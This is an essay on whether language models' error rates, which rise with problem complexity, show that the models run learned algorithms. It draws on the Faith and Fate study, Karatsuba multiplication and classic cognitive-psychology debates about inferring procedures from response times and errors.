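# Whether language model error rates that grow with problem complexity show learned algorithms

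## What does it mean for a language model to run an algorithm?

Language models are neural networks that developers train to continue text. People also use them for arithmetic, logic puzzles and planning, and on such tasks the models' answers get worse as the problems get bigger. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to multiply pairs of 3-digit numbers, and 59% of its answers were correct. For 4-digit numbers, only 4% were correct, according to *Faith and fate*, a blog post by Dziri (2023) on the same study. Later models can handle bigger problems, but their accuracy still falls as the problems grow. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found this decline in Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, on tasks as simple as reversing a list.

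Researchers disagree about whether the fall in accuracy on more complex problems shows that models have learned an algorithm. Dziri and colleagues take it as a sign of pattern matching, in which answers come from resemblance to training examples rather than from a procedure that covers every case. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that accuracy dropped as simple ciphers took more steps to decode. They called the drop "a hallmark of noisy reasoning", meaning that the model follows a correct procedure but sometimes makes mistakes. To settle the disagreement, we first need to know what it would mean for a language model to run an algorithm, and where in the model that could happen.

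### Inside one pass or across written steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short groups of digits. To produce the next token, the network turns each token so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets one position in the text draw on the vectors at earlier positions, and a second step that transforms the result. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with a high score. One run through the network is called a forward pass. The software adds the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass.

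A language model applies the same number of layers in each pass whether it is multiplying 7 × 49 or two 20-digit numbers. This limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence within a single pass, so *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) relates the depth of a calculation to the number of layers in the network. When a model has to answer directly, the limit matters most at the first token, because the model writes the product from left to right, while the school method produces the leading digits last, after all the carries.

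A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It loosens the limit because the model can read this text back, so the result of one pass becomes an input to later ones. Prabhakar and colleagues, for instance, prompted models to decode a cipher with one line of text per letter. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 learn in training to write a long chain of thought unprompted.

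A procedure can therefore run inside a forward pass, where its intermediate values are activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), or across written steps, where they are tokens. One of the worked solutions that Dziri and colleagues wrote for their models shows how to multiply 35 by 90. Its steps include multiplying 9 by 5 to get 45, writing down the 5 and carrying the 4, then multiplying 9 by 3 and adding the carried 4 to get 31. A model that writes such steps correctly and uses them to get its answer follows the school method across its text. Those steps don't show how the model gets from 5 × 9 to 45 within a single pass, and it could simply have memorized that product. Likewise, a mechanism that adds two short numbers within one pass would not show that the model can keep a long written addition in order.

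Evidence about how a model performs when it answers directly is therefore not evidence about how it performs when it writes out steps, or the reverse. Dziri and colleagues report that GPT-4's score on 3-digit products rose from 59% to 92% when the prompt included worked examples of the written steps, so the same model had quite different error rates on the same task. The written steps also don't reliably show how the model reached its answer. In one test, on products of a 4-digit and a 2-digit number, the researchers found at least one error in the written steps for 82.3% of the correct final answers.

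### Functions, algorithms and slips

A mathematical function specifies only which output goes with each input. Multiplication, for example, pairs 7 and 49 with 343. An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output, and most functions can be computed by many different algorithms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, gives the example of sorting, which can be done by bubble sort, merge sort or quick sort. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order until none are left. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Someone who sees only the input and output lists cannot tell which algorithm was used.

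In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr built this distinction into a scheme of three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and their physical realisation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They point out that nobody programs a language model's algorithms; whatever algorithms it has form during training, in billions of numerical weights. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside researchers can often study only the models' behaviour.

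Psychologists use reaction times to infer the steps in a mental process. In a classic experiment that Ku and colleagues describe, people took longer to confirm that a canary can fly than to confirm that it can sing. The proposed explanation was that the judgement about flying takes two mental steps (a canary is a bird, and birds fly), while the one about singing takes one. Reaction times are of little use with a network that runs through the same number of layers on every pass, so researchers have to use error rates for a similar purpose.

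To run a particular algorithm, a language model must compute the algorithm's intermediate values, in its activations or in its text, and each value must depend on earlier values in the way the algorithm prescribes. Correct outputs are not enough, because other algorithms can give the same outputs. For example, if a model multiplies 7 by 49 by the school method, its activations or text must represent the partial product 63 (7 × 9), and changing that value to 64 would change the answer from 343 to 344.

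A model can meet this condition and still make mistakes. Prabhakar and colleagues contrast symbolic reasoning, which applies exact rules and should decode every cipher correctly, with noisy reasoning, which applies the same rules but has some chance of error at each intermediate operation. Noisy reasoning is thus a noisy algorithm. Its per-step error rate is the chance that a single step goes wrong, given correct inputs to that step. Suppose that this rate is 1%, that errors are independent and that no later error corrects an earlier one. A 16-step run then gives the right answer about 85% of the time, and a 64-step run about 53%. A child who knows long multiplication but sometimes forgets a carry is also running a noisy algorithm. Ku and colleagues relate such cases to the distinction in cognitive science between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (the observed behaviour).

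A heuristic fails differently. It is a rule that gives a right or nearly right result on only some inputs, so it can give a wrong answer even when carried out flawlessly. For example, someone who estimates 4,013 × 2,008 by multiplying only the leading digits and counting the places will get 8,000,000, which is close to the true product of 8,058,104 but wrong in four of its seven digits.

### The computation graph of 7 × 49

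To compare a model's errors with an algorithm, we need a description of what the algorithm does on a given input. Dziri and colleagues use a computation graph, which has a node for each value in the run and an arrow from each value to every value the algorithm computes from it. Their example is 7 × 49 by the school method, which multiplies 7 by 9 and by 4 to get 63 and 28, moves the 28 one place to the left to make 280, and adds 63 and 280.

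| Level | Values | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | digits of the problem |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 2, 8 | digits of 63 and of 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 + 8, the tens column |
| 4 | 1, 4 | carry and digit of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 1, the hundreds column |
| 6 | 343 | the digits 3, 4 and 3 joined |

A value's level is the length of the longest path to it from the digits of the problem. The graph's reasoning depth is its highest level, which here is six, reached by the chain 7 → 63 → 6 → 14 → 1 → 3 → 343. Working in parallel would not speed up this chain, because each value in it depends on the one before.

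Width is meant to capture how many values the procedure must hold at the same time. Dziri and colleagues find each value's shortest distance from the inputs and define width as the number of values at the most common distance. In this graph the most common distance is two steps, shared by the four values 6, 3, 2 and 8, so the width is four. They also define average parallelism as the number of values divided by the depth, which is about 2.3 for 14 values and a depth of six.

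These numbers can change even when we only swap the order of the factors, which leaves the answer the same. To multiply 49 by 7, instead of 7 by 49, the school method needs only one row. 7 × 9 is 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. 7 × 4 is 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34. The graph of this run has 11 values and a depth of five.

### Whose cost?

A difficulty profile is how a model's error rate varies with problem size or structure. Measuring it requires no theory of how the model works. A complexity measure is a count of what a specific algorithm does on a problem, such as its steps, depth or carries. According to Scientific American, computer scientists prefer to count steps rather than seconds because seconds depend on the hardware.

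The number of steps in 4-digit multiplication depends on the algorithm. The school method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 one-digit multiplications. In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that needs only nine multiplications.

Karatsuba's method is easiest to see with two-digit numbers. For 23 × 41, the school method forms four products: 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Only the sum of the middle two is needed, 2 + 12 = 14. Karatsuba's method gets that sum from the outer products, 8 and 3, and one new product, (2 − 3) × (1 − 4) = 3, since 8 + 3 + 3 = 14. The answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943, found with three products instead of four. For longer numbers, the method works recursively. It splits each 4-digit factor into two 2-digit halves, forms three products of 2-digit numbers, and breaks each of those into three one-digit products. Multiplying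 two 8-digit numbers takes 27 one-digit products, compared with 64 by the school method. Karatsuba's method also needs extra additions and subtractions, which these counts leave out.

A lookup table stores the answer to every problem, so finding one takes a single step whatever the problem's size. But larger problems need a larger table, because it must have an entry for each pair of k-digit numbers, and there are 9 × 10^(k−1) numbers with k digits.

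| Digits in each factor | School method: one-digit products | Karatsuba: one-digit products | Lookup: steps | Lookup: entries in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 81 million |
| 8 | 64 | 27 | 1 | 8.1 quadrillion |

Long multiplication, Karatsuba's algorithm and a lookup table all compute the same function on the numbers they cover, but they take different amounts of work. When the number of digits doubles, the work grows fourfold for long multiplication, threefold for Karatsuba's algorithm and not at all for lookup. A researcher who plots a model's errors against the number of digits therefore still needs to choose a specific algorithm before comparing the errors with the amount of work.

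The number of steps also depends on the method in tasks other than multiplication. Ito and colleagues describe calculations as circuits of sums and products, and observe that a factorised expression and its mathematically equivalent expanded form have different circuits. For example, a × (b + c) takes one multiplication, while a × b + a × c takes two. Prabhakar and colleagues use ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 25 takes 25 steps per letter going backwards, but only one going forwards.

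### From errors to an algorithm

With these terms, we can state in full the reasoning from a difficulty profile to an algorithm. Let A be an algorithm for some task, such as the school method for multiplication, and let C be one of its cost measures, such as the number of one-digit products.

1. A gives the correct output for every input of the task, and C counts what A does on each problem.
2. A system that runs A with a small chance of error at each step makes more errors on problems where C is higher.
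3. The model's error rate rises with C.
4. A system that did not run A, but relied on pattern matching or heuristics, would not show this rise.

Conclusion: the model produces its answers by running A, with occasional slips.

The opposite argument shares the third premise. According to this argument, a system that had learned A would apply the same rules at every size and stay accurate, so the model, which does not stay accurate, never learned A. Anyone making either argument must also specify how the model produced its answers. If it answered directly, the conclusion is about what happens within forward passes; if it wrote a chain of thought first, the conclusion is about the written procedure and the passes that produce each line of it.

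## When is a match between difficulty and cost evidence for an algorithm?

Long before language models existed, psychologists inferred the procedures people use from their response times and mistakes. Some of those inferences turned out to be wrong, for reasons that also apply to language models.

### Same answers, different procedures

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, borrows the example of a computer that turns the inputs 1 to 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It may be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, since the product is zero for the inputs 1 to 5 and 120 for the input 6. Or it may add 2n − n instead of n. The two rules give the same output for every input, but the computer would go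 through different intermediate states under each. Buller's definition of strong equivalence therefore requires the intermediate states of two procedures to correspond one to one, and the moves between states to correspond too.

The psychologist Michael Dawson adds in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of his textbook, that strongly equivalent systems must share their basic operations, which a system performs directly rather than building them from simpler steps. By either standard, long multiplication and a lookup table are only weakly equivalent. Someone who claims that a language model multiplies by the school method is claiming more than weak equivalence.

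The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed using what he called relative complexity evidence. Researchers rank a set of problems by how much work a proposed procedure does on each, for instance by counting its elementary steps. They then rank the same problems by how long people take to solve them or how often people get them wrong. A difference between the rankings counts against the procedure.

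One of Dawson's examples is an experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people short lists of digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. If people check the remembered digits one by one and stop when they find a match, they check about half the list, on average, before a "yes" answer and the whole list before a "no" answer, so lengthening the list would slow "no" answers twice as much. If they always check the whole list, lengthening it would slow both answers equally, which is what Sternberg found. Both procedures give the same answers and take longer on longer lists, so Sternberg could not have told from the slowdown alone which one people used.

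### How children add

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, timed thirty first graders on every addition with a sum of at most 5. The children made too few errors to analyse, so the researchers used the times of correct answers. They compared five counting procedures, such as starting at zero and counting through both numbers, or starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller. For each procedure, they assumed that setting the starting number takes a constant time and that every count adds the same amount. Counting up from the larger number fitted best, with about 3.3 seconds for the start and 0.7 seconds per count.

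Groen and Parkman (1972) repeated the exercise with problems up to 5 + 4. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that the smaller number was again the best predictor of first graders' times, which rose by 410 milliseconds each time that number increased by one. On this account, a child solves 2 + 4 by thinking "4, 5, 6". Sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, were an exception. Children solved them faster and took no longer when the numbers were larger, so Groen and Parkman suggested that they remembered the answers.

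In adults, each unit of the smaller number added only 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. They proposed that adults nearly always remember the answer and count only when memory fails, on about 5% of trials. This would explain the small increase, since 5% of 410 milliseconds is about 20. Average response times can therefore rise as a counting procedure predicts even if people rarely count.

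Robert Siegler found a similar problem in the children's data. In a 1987 study, *The perils of averaging data over strategies*, he timed young children on simple additions and collected their accounts of how they had solved them. He summarises the results in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988). Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. But the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. On the rest they reported one of four other strategies, and most children used at least three of the five. Counting from one and remembering the answer are among the most common strategies young children use.

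Siegler then separated the trials by reported strategy. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in their times. For the other strategies, it always explained less than 40%. So the children's reports appear largely accurate, and the standard account of how they add was wrong for most trials.

An average can hide a mix of strategies. Suppose a child counts up on 36% of trials, at one second per count, and remembers the answer on the rest, which takes the same time whatever the numbers. Her average time will rise in a straight line, by 0.36 seconds per count. A researcher who sees only the averages will conclude that she always counts, and almost three times as fast as she really does.

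Even when people use a single strategy, a rise in response times can have more than one explanation. Suppes and Groen pointed out that a child who looked up answers in a mental table could produce the same times as one who counted up from the larger number, given suitable assumptions about how long scanning the table takes. Larger sums are also rarer in school textbooks, as Barrouillet and Thevenot note, so people may take longer to remember them because they have practised them less.

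Researchers still dispute whether adults add small numbers by counting or by remembering the sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot timed 91 students on additions of numbers from 1 to 4, found that times rose steadily with both numbers, and suggested that adults may count very fast and without noticing. Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reply that an existing theory of how people retrieve sums from memory predicts the same times. They also compare problems with equal sums. In a later version of the fast-counting theory, people count through both numbers, so 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long. But in an experiment with 90 adults, people took 817 milliseconds on average to add 1 and 4, and 886 to add 2 and 3. This is good evidence against counting through both numbers, but not against counting up from the larger number, which takes one count for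 1 + 4 and two for 2 + 3.

### What is a step, and what does it cost?

All these comparisons depend on what we treat as a single step and how hard we think each step is. Solving 5 + 5 takes ten counts if a child starts from one, but only five if the child counts up from five. If every count were equally hard, children should always prefer to count up. But young children are slower and make more errors per count when they continue from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. When Siegler built this difference into a computer simulation of children's addition, the simulation came to favour counting from one on 5 + 5, as young children do.

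Error rates raise the same problem. Suppose that a language model multiplies 4-digit numbers correctly 85% of the time and 8-digit numbers 53% of the time. The school method would give these figures if 1% of its one-digit multiplications were wrong and it made no other errors. Karatsuba's method, which needs fewer one-digit multiplications, would also give 85% at four digits if 1.8% of them were wrong. At eight digits it would give about 61% if that error rate stayed the same, but 53% if the rate rose to 2.35%, perhaps because there is more to keep track of in longer problems. The accuracy figures therefore favour the school method only if we assume that one-digit multiplications are equally reliable in short and long problems.

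Pylyshyn made a similar objection to a famous result about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two figures, shown at different angles, were identical or mirror images. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the figures. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental picture through the angles in between, in an analogue medium. In Pylyshyn's terms, an analogue medium is one in which the brain's built-in physical properties, rather than rules or knowledge, determine how the rotation proceeds.

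Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, objected that a procedure working on symbolic descriptions of the figures could produce the same times. He therefore tested a prediction on which the explanations differed. If a whole picture rotates as a unit, its speed should not depend on how complex the figure is or on what the person has to do with it afterwards. He asked people to rotate a figure mentally and judge whether a smaller shape was part of it. The apparent speed of rotation changed with practice, the figure and the comparison people had to make, and it was higher when the smaller shape was a natural part of the figure. He concluded that people work through the figure piece by piece. A defender of whole-image rotation could reply that complex images are "heavier" and so turn more slowly, but Pylyshyn found this implausible, and it would not explain why the later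 comparison affects the speed.

Sometimes the instructions produce the pattern. In experiments that Dawson describes, people pictured a map they had memorised and took longer to move their attention between two places when the places were further apart. Liam Bannon replicated this, but suspected that people took longer because the instructions told them to press a button when they "arrived". When he instead asked them for the compass direction from one place to the other, distance no longer affected how long they took.

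Buller's objection is more general. A procedure is an abstract series of steps, and a step has no duration until some hardware carries it out. Suppose that people take longer on problem P than on problem Q. A theory on which P takes more steps can explain this, but so can a theory on which Q takes more steps, if the brain carries out the steps for Q faster. Buller concludes that response times cannot decide between such theories unless each type of step corresponds to a type of brain process and the theories specify which one.

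According to Buller, repeating the measurements answers the objection only if we already assume that the same type of step uses the same type of brain process each time. Under that assumption, if everyone takes longer on P every time, it is improbable that the steps for Q always happen to run on faster brain processes.

Pylyshyn gives a better reply, in answer to a related argument that behaviour cannot reveal how the mind represents things. He grants that a theorist can always protect one part of a theory by adjusting another, but argues that a mechanism adjusted to fit one experiment must also fit others. Physicists face the same problem, since different combinations of mass and force could explain a few observations. In Buller's case, someone who claims that the steps for Q are fast must accept that they are fast in every other task that uses them, which researchers can test. I think this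 answers the claim that behaviour can never decide between theories, but not Buller's point about costs.

### Mistakes and intermediate states

Buller also dismisses error rates as a way to choose between theories. He defines rival theories as reproducing every answer that people give, including the wrong ones, so errors cannot distinguish between them. But he concedes in a note that real theories never match this perfectly. For example, the school method and Karatsuba's method agree when every step goes right, but will often produce different wrong answers when steps can go wrong.

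Dawson therefore distinguishes between how often people go wrong and what they answer when they do, and calls the wrong answers themselves error evidence. In one study of briefly shown letters, people mistook E for F or L more often than the reverse, which a simple count of errors would not have shown. The pattern makes sense if people recognise a letter by collecting its strokes, because someone who misses one stroke of an E is left with an F.

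Mistakes can also be misleading evidence for an algorithm. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many, and get 28 or 36. Siegler reports that children answering from memory and adults under time pressure make the same kinds of mistakes. He suggests that children come to associate a problem with the answers they have given to it, right or wrong. A procedure's mistakes can therefore persist after people have stopped using it.

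Dawson's other category is intermediate-state evidence, which concerns what a system represents on the way to its answer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. From one person's words, they drew a graph of 238 nodes, most of them successive states of his knowledge about the puzzle. They then wrote a 14-rule program that accounted for about 80% of the graph. Such evidence is much more detailed than a ranking of problems by difficulty. But it relies on what people say about their own thinking, and Buller cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which such reports were often wrong. Even an accurate report leaves out the elementary steps, such as how someone added the digits before carrying the 1.

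### The likelihood-ratio test

Buller counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour at least one theory over another. We can put this in terms of probabilities. Let A be the proposed algorithm. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a difficulty profile if the model runs A, divided by the probability of seeing the same profile if it does something else. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply our earlier odds on A by this ratio:

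odds on A after seeing the profile = odds before × P(profile if A) / P(profile if not A)

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to multiply by a noisy version of the school method or by pattern matching, and we then find that it makes more errors on longer numbers. We might give this result a probability of 0.9 under the school method, since there are more steps to get wrong, and 0.8 under pattern matching, since long numbers are less likely to resemble anything in the training data. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability of the school method from 50% to about 53%, so the result is very weak evidence for the school method even though it fits that method very well.

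Now suppose we compare problems of the same length that are equally familiar from training but take different numbers of steps under the school method, and we find that errors rise with the number of steps. If this result has a probability of 0.9 under the school method and only 0.1 under pattern matching, the ratio is 9, and the probability of the school method rises from 50% to 90%. The evidence is stronger than before only because pattern matching fits this result badly, since the school method fits it no better than it fit the earlier one.

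These numbers are illustrative, and in practice there will be several rival explanations. If pattern matching and some heuristic are equally likely alternatives, and the second result has a probability of 0.8 under the heuristic, its average probability without the algorithm is 0.45. The ratio then falls from 9 to 2. Testing more lengths won't help much either if errors would keep rising under every rival explanation.

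The same test applies to the argument that rising errors show the model learned no algorithm. Rising errors are strong evidence against a flawless run of the algorithm, which would make no errors at any length, but they are not evidence against a noisy run if errors are at least as likely to rise under a noisy run as under pattern matching.

### From people to language models

The likelihood ratio works the same way for any system, but the measurements differ. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it has no equivalent of a child taking 410 milliseconds longer for each count. The length of a model's chain of thought is a closer equivalent to response time, although a model can also write more without doing more steps.

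Error rates can't simply replace response times, because the two change differently as steps are added. The times of successive steps add up, so total time rises in a straight line if every step takes equally long. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so if the steps are independent and have equal error rates, accuracy falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Error rates can even stay flat while times rise. In Barrouillet and Thevenot's experiment, adults' times climbed, but their error rates stayed between 0% and 0.7% and had little to do with the size of the sum. A language model that carries out every step reliably will also have a flat error rate, so a flat error rate doesn't show that it looked up the answers.

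The averaging problem also applies to language models, which may use different strategies on different problems. Siegler could separate his trials by strategy because he asked children what they had done, and their solution times supported their reports. A language model's written steps are a less reliable guide to its strategy, because Dziri and colleagues often found errors in the steps before a correct answer.

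Buller wanted facts about the hardware, which are easier to get for language models than for people. Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation and change it to see what happens to the answer. They still have to work out which of the network's operations correspond to steps of an algorithm. Researchers without the weights need problems on which a noisy algorithm would produce different errors from the alternatives.

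## What did the tests on multiplication, logic grids and dynamic programming find?

*Faith and Fate*, the 2023 study in which GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit products right, plotted accuracy against problem size. Dziri and colleagues also trained a model on the tasks, compared the models' written steps with those of an algorithm, and counted how often parts of each calculation occurred in the training data. They concluded that language models solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching", meaning they string together pieces of calculation that resemble pieces from training.

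The tests ran between January and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 and on two openly available models, LLaMA and Flan-T5. All five are now several generations old, so their scores matter less here than the inference from their errors to the procedure they used.

### Three tasks, one algorithm each

For multiplication, with factors of up to five digits, Dziri and colleagues built their computation graphs from the school method.

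The second task was the logic grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to fill a grid with the name, sport, car and other attributes of the person in each house in a row. In one three-house example, a clue places Arnold in house 3, which fills a cell at once. Other clues are that Eric loves basketball and that the tennis fan lives next to the soccer fan. The basketball fan must therefore live at one end of the row, and since Arnold is in house 3, Eric is in house 1. The algorithm that the graphs represent solves puzzles this way, always filling the cell that needs the fewest clues. Each node is a partly filled grid.

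The last task was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible, without choosing two neighbours. Dynamic programming solves a problem like this by solving smaller versions first and reusing their answers. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the algorithm starts from the right. The best total from the last number alone is 2, and from the last two numbers it is 5. From the last three it is still 5, because 1 + 2 is only 3. From the last four it is 2 + 5 = 7, and from the whole list it is 3 + 5 = 8. The algorithm then goes through the list from the left and marks the numbers that produced this total, 3 and 5.

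Like multiplication, these two tasks can be solved with other algorithms, which have different graphs. For example, someone could solve a logic grid by guessing an entry and looking for contradictions, or solve the number task by trying every allowed selection.

### Near-perfect within the training sizes, near zero beyond them

Without training on the tasks, the models were nearly perfect on the smallest problems and almost always wrong on the largest. Accuracy also fell as average parallelism rose. But in multiplication, average parallelism grows with the number of digits, so this adds little to the finding that multiplying longer numbers is harder.

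The models may have seen too few examples, so Dziri and colleagues finetuned GPT-3, training it further on a single task. They used questions paired with answers that showed no working, and held back some problems for testing.

| Task | Training pairs | Largest training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | 4 × 2 digits and 3 × 3 digits |
| Logic grid | about 41,000 | 4 houses, 4 attributes |
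| Choosing numbers | about 142,000 | lists of 5 numbers |

GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues then finetuned it on worked solutions instead, with products of up to 3 × 2 digits. It again made almost no errors within the training sizes, but failed completely on problems with wider or deeper graphs.

A noisy algorithm with a steady error rate would not fail so abruptly. Suppose GPT-3 got 99% of 3 × 2-digit products right, each of which takes six one-digit multiplications. With the same error rate per multiplication, it would get 98.5% of 3 × 3-digit products right, which take nine. So the finetuned GPT-3 did not learn a version of the school method that works at every length, although it may have learned a procedure specific to the lengths in its training data. We can't infer from this how GPT-4 multiplies,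 because Dziri and colleagues did not finetune it.

Dziri and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from too little training or from the way digits were grouped into tokens. Some networks start to generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. To test for this, they spent $50,000 on 60 passes through the multiplication answers and $40,000 on 40 passes through the worked solutions, but saw no improvement on larger problems. To test whether the grouping of digits caused the errors, they trained GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch with one token per digit. After 90 million examples of up to 4 × 4 digits, it still failed on 3 × 3-digit products.

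### Were the parts of right answers more familiar?

The phrase "subgraph matching" comes from how Dziri and colleagues counted training examples. For each value in a model's written working, they counted the examples that contained the same subgraph, meaning the value and everything that led to it. In 7 × 49, for example, the value 63 comes from 7 and 9, so its subgraph occurs in any training problem that multiplies those digits. The value 14, in the tens column, comes from adding the 6 carried from 7 × 9 = 63 to the 8 in 7 × 4 = 28. Its subgraph is much rarer because it needs a 7, a 4 and a 9 in the right places.

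Dziri and colleagues then compared problems the model got right with problems it got wrong. At equal depth, subgraphs from right answers had appeared in training much more often than those from wrong answers, both in multiplication and in the number task. The deepest subgraphs had almost never appeared in training, whether the answer was right or wrong. They took the difference as a sign that the model succeeds when it can match familiar pieces.

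The comparison has a flaw that favours their conclusion. They define the measure using subgraphs from the model's own working, and the training solutions contain no mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 73, the counts for that value and every value that depends on it are zero. Wrong answers would therefore contain fewer familiar subgraphs even if familiarity had no effect on accuracy.

Less familiar subgraphs also tend to involve more work. A subgraph that uses five particular digits is far rarer than one that uses two, and it has more steps that can go wrong. Comparing subgraphs of equal depth removes only part of this overlap, because they can come from problems of different lengths, and a noisy algorithm would also make more mistakes on the longer problems. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need problems with the same number of steps whose parts differ in how often they occur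 in training.

### Why the first and last digits are easy

Models often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong. Dziri and colleagues explained this with relative information gain, the share of our uncertainty about one part of the answer that disappears once we know some part of the problem:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is one or more digits of the problem, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The gain is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

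The last digit of a product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. Knowing the last digit of one factor leaves about 2.36 bits on average, so the gain is 0.67 / 3.03, or 0.22. Knowing the last digits of both factors leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is 1. For example, 347 × 582 has to end in 4 because 7 × 2 is 14. The first digits of both factors have a gain of about 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but only 0.09 for the second digit. The last digits of both factors have a gain of about 0.10 for the second-last digit.

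According to Dziri and colleagues, models learn these correlations and use them to predict the outer digits without doing the whole calculation. But the school method also makes the outer digits easier. When we multiply two 3-digit numbers, the last column contains one product of two digits, while the middle column contains three. The first digit comes at the end of the calculation, but an error further right affects it only by changing a carry that reaches it. Occasional random errors in the school method would therefore also fall mostly on the middle digits, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

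The number task separates guessing from a noisy run of the algorithm somewhat better. Whether the algorithm chooses a number depends on the whole list, but the number's own value is a good clue, since a large number is usually worth taking. This clue is strongest for the first number (a gain of 0.69) and the last (about 0.61), and weaker for those in between (around 0.5). When GPT-4 wrote out its working, its choices were most accurate at the same two positions. The algorithm chooses from left to right, and each choice depends on the one before, so a noisy run should do well on the first choice but not especially well on the last. The results favour guessing only modestly, however, because GPT-4 was accurate at every position and an early slip often leaves the last choice unaffected.

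### What kinds of mistakes appear in the working?

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the written steps into three types. Suppose a model multiplying 7 by 49 writes 7 × 9 = 73. This is a local error, because the inputs are right but the step is wrong. The model now has a 7 in the tens column where there should be a 6. If it then correctly writes 7 + 8 = 15, the 15 is a propagation error, a correct calculation with a wrong input. If it writes 7 + 8 = 14 instead, this is a restoration error. The sum is wrong, but 14 is what a correct run would have at this point, so the model can still reach the right answer, 343.

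Dziri and colleagues examined GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt and GPT-3 after finetuning on worked solutions. In both, nearly all values close to the start of the graph were correct and correctly derived, but this share fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. They inferred that the models had memorized single steps but could not combine them into a longer calculation.

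A noisy algorithm would produce the same pattern. In a chain of ten steps with a 5% error rate per step, where no later mistake undoes an earlier one, about 60% of runs would still be fully correct after the tenth step. Only 3% would make their first mistake at that step, while 35% would carry out the step correctly on a wrong input. Dziri and colleagues themselves prove that such errors accumulate quickly under certain assumptions. Propagation errors even count in favour of an algorithm, because a model that writes 7 + 8 = 15 is using the value it wrote earlier, as the school method requires.

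Restoration errors are harder to explain in this way. They were common in the logic grids and the number task. They were rare in multiplication, yet 82.3% of the correct 4 × 2-digit answers followed faulty working. If a model were following the school method with random slips, a slip in the working would usually make the answer wrong. A correct answer after faulty working therefore probably did not come from the working as written.

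Two details weaken this evidence. The model rarely solved problems larger than those in its finetuning data, and the 4 × 2-digit problems were larger, so the 82.3% must be a share of a small number of right answers. Dziri and colleagues also counted a value as wrong if it did not appear in their graph. This probably makes little difference in multiplication, because the model had learned to copy one layout. But a logic grid can be filled in several valid orders, and a model that used a different order from the graph's would appear to reach the right answer by wrong steps.

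Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model remembered the products from its original training data. That is plausible for short multiplications but less so for a 4-digit number times a 2-digit number, since there are 810,000 such pairs. The model may instead have worked out part of the answer within its forward passes. The researchers had no access to the models' activations and acknowledge that they could only establish correlations between parts of the text.

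### Learning the parts does not make the whole easy

*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) more directly supports the claim that models fail to combine steps. The researchers trained small LLaMA models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. For multiplication, they also trained the models on its two parts, multiplying a number by a single digit and adding. For the number task, they trained the models on the step that updates the running total.

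The models learned all of the parts. But they needed more examples to learn the whole task than to learn all of its parts put together, and practising the parts hardly helped. A learner that reused the parts should have needed only a few examples of how to combine them.

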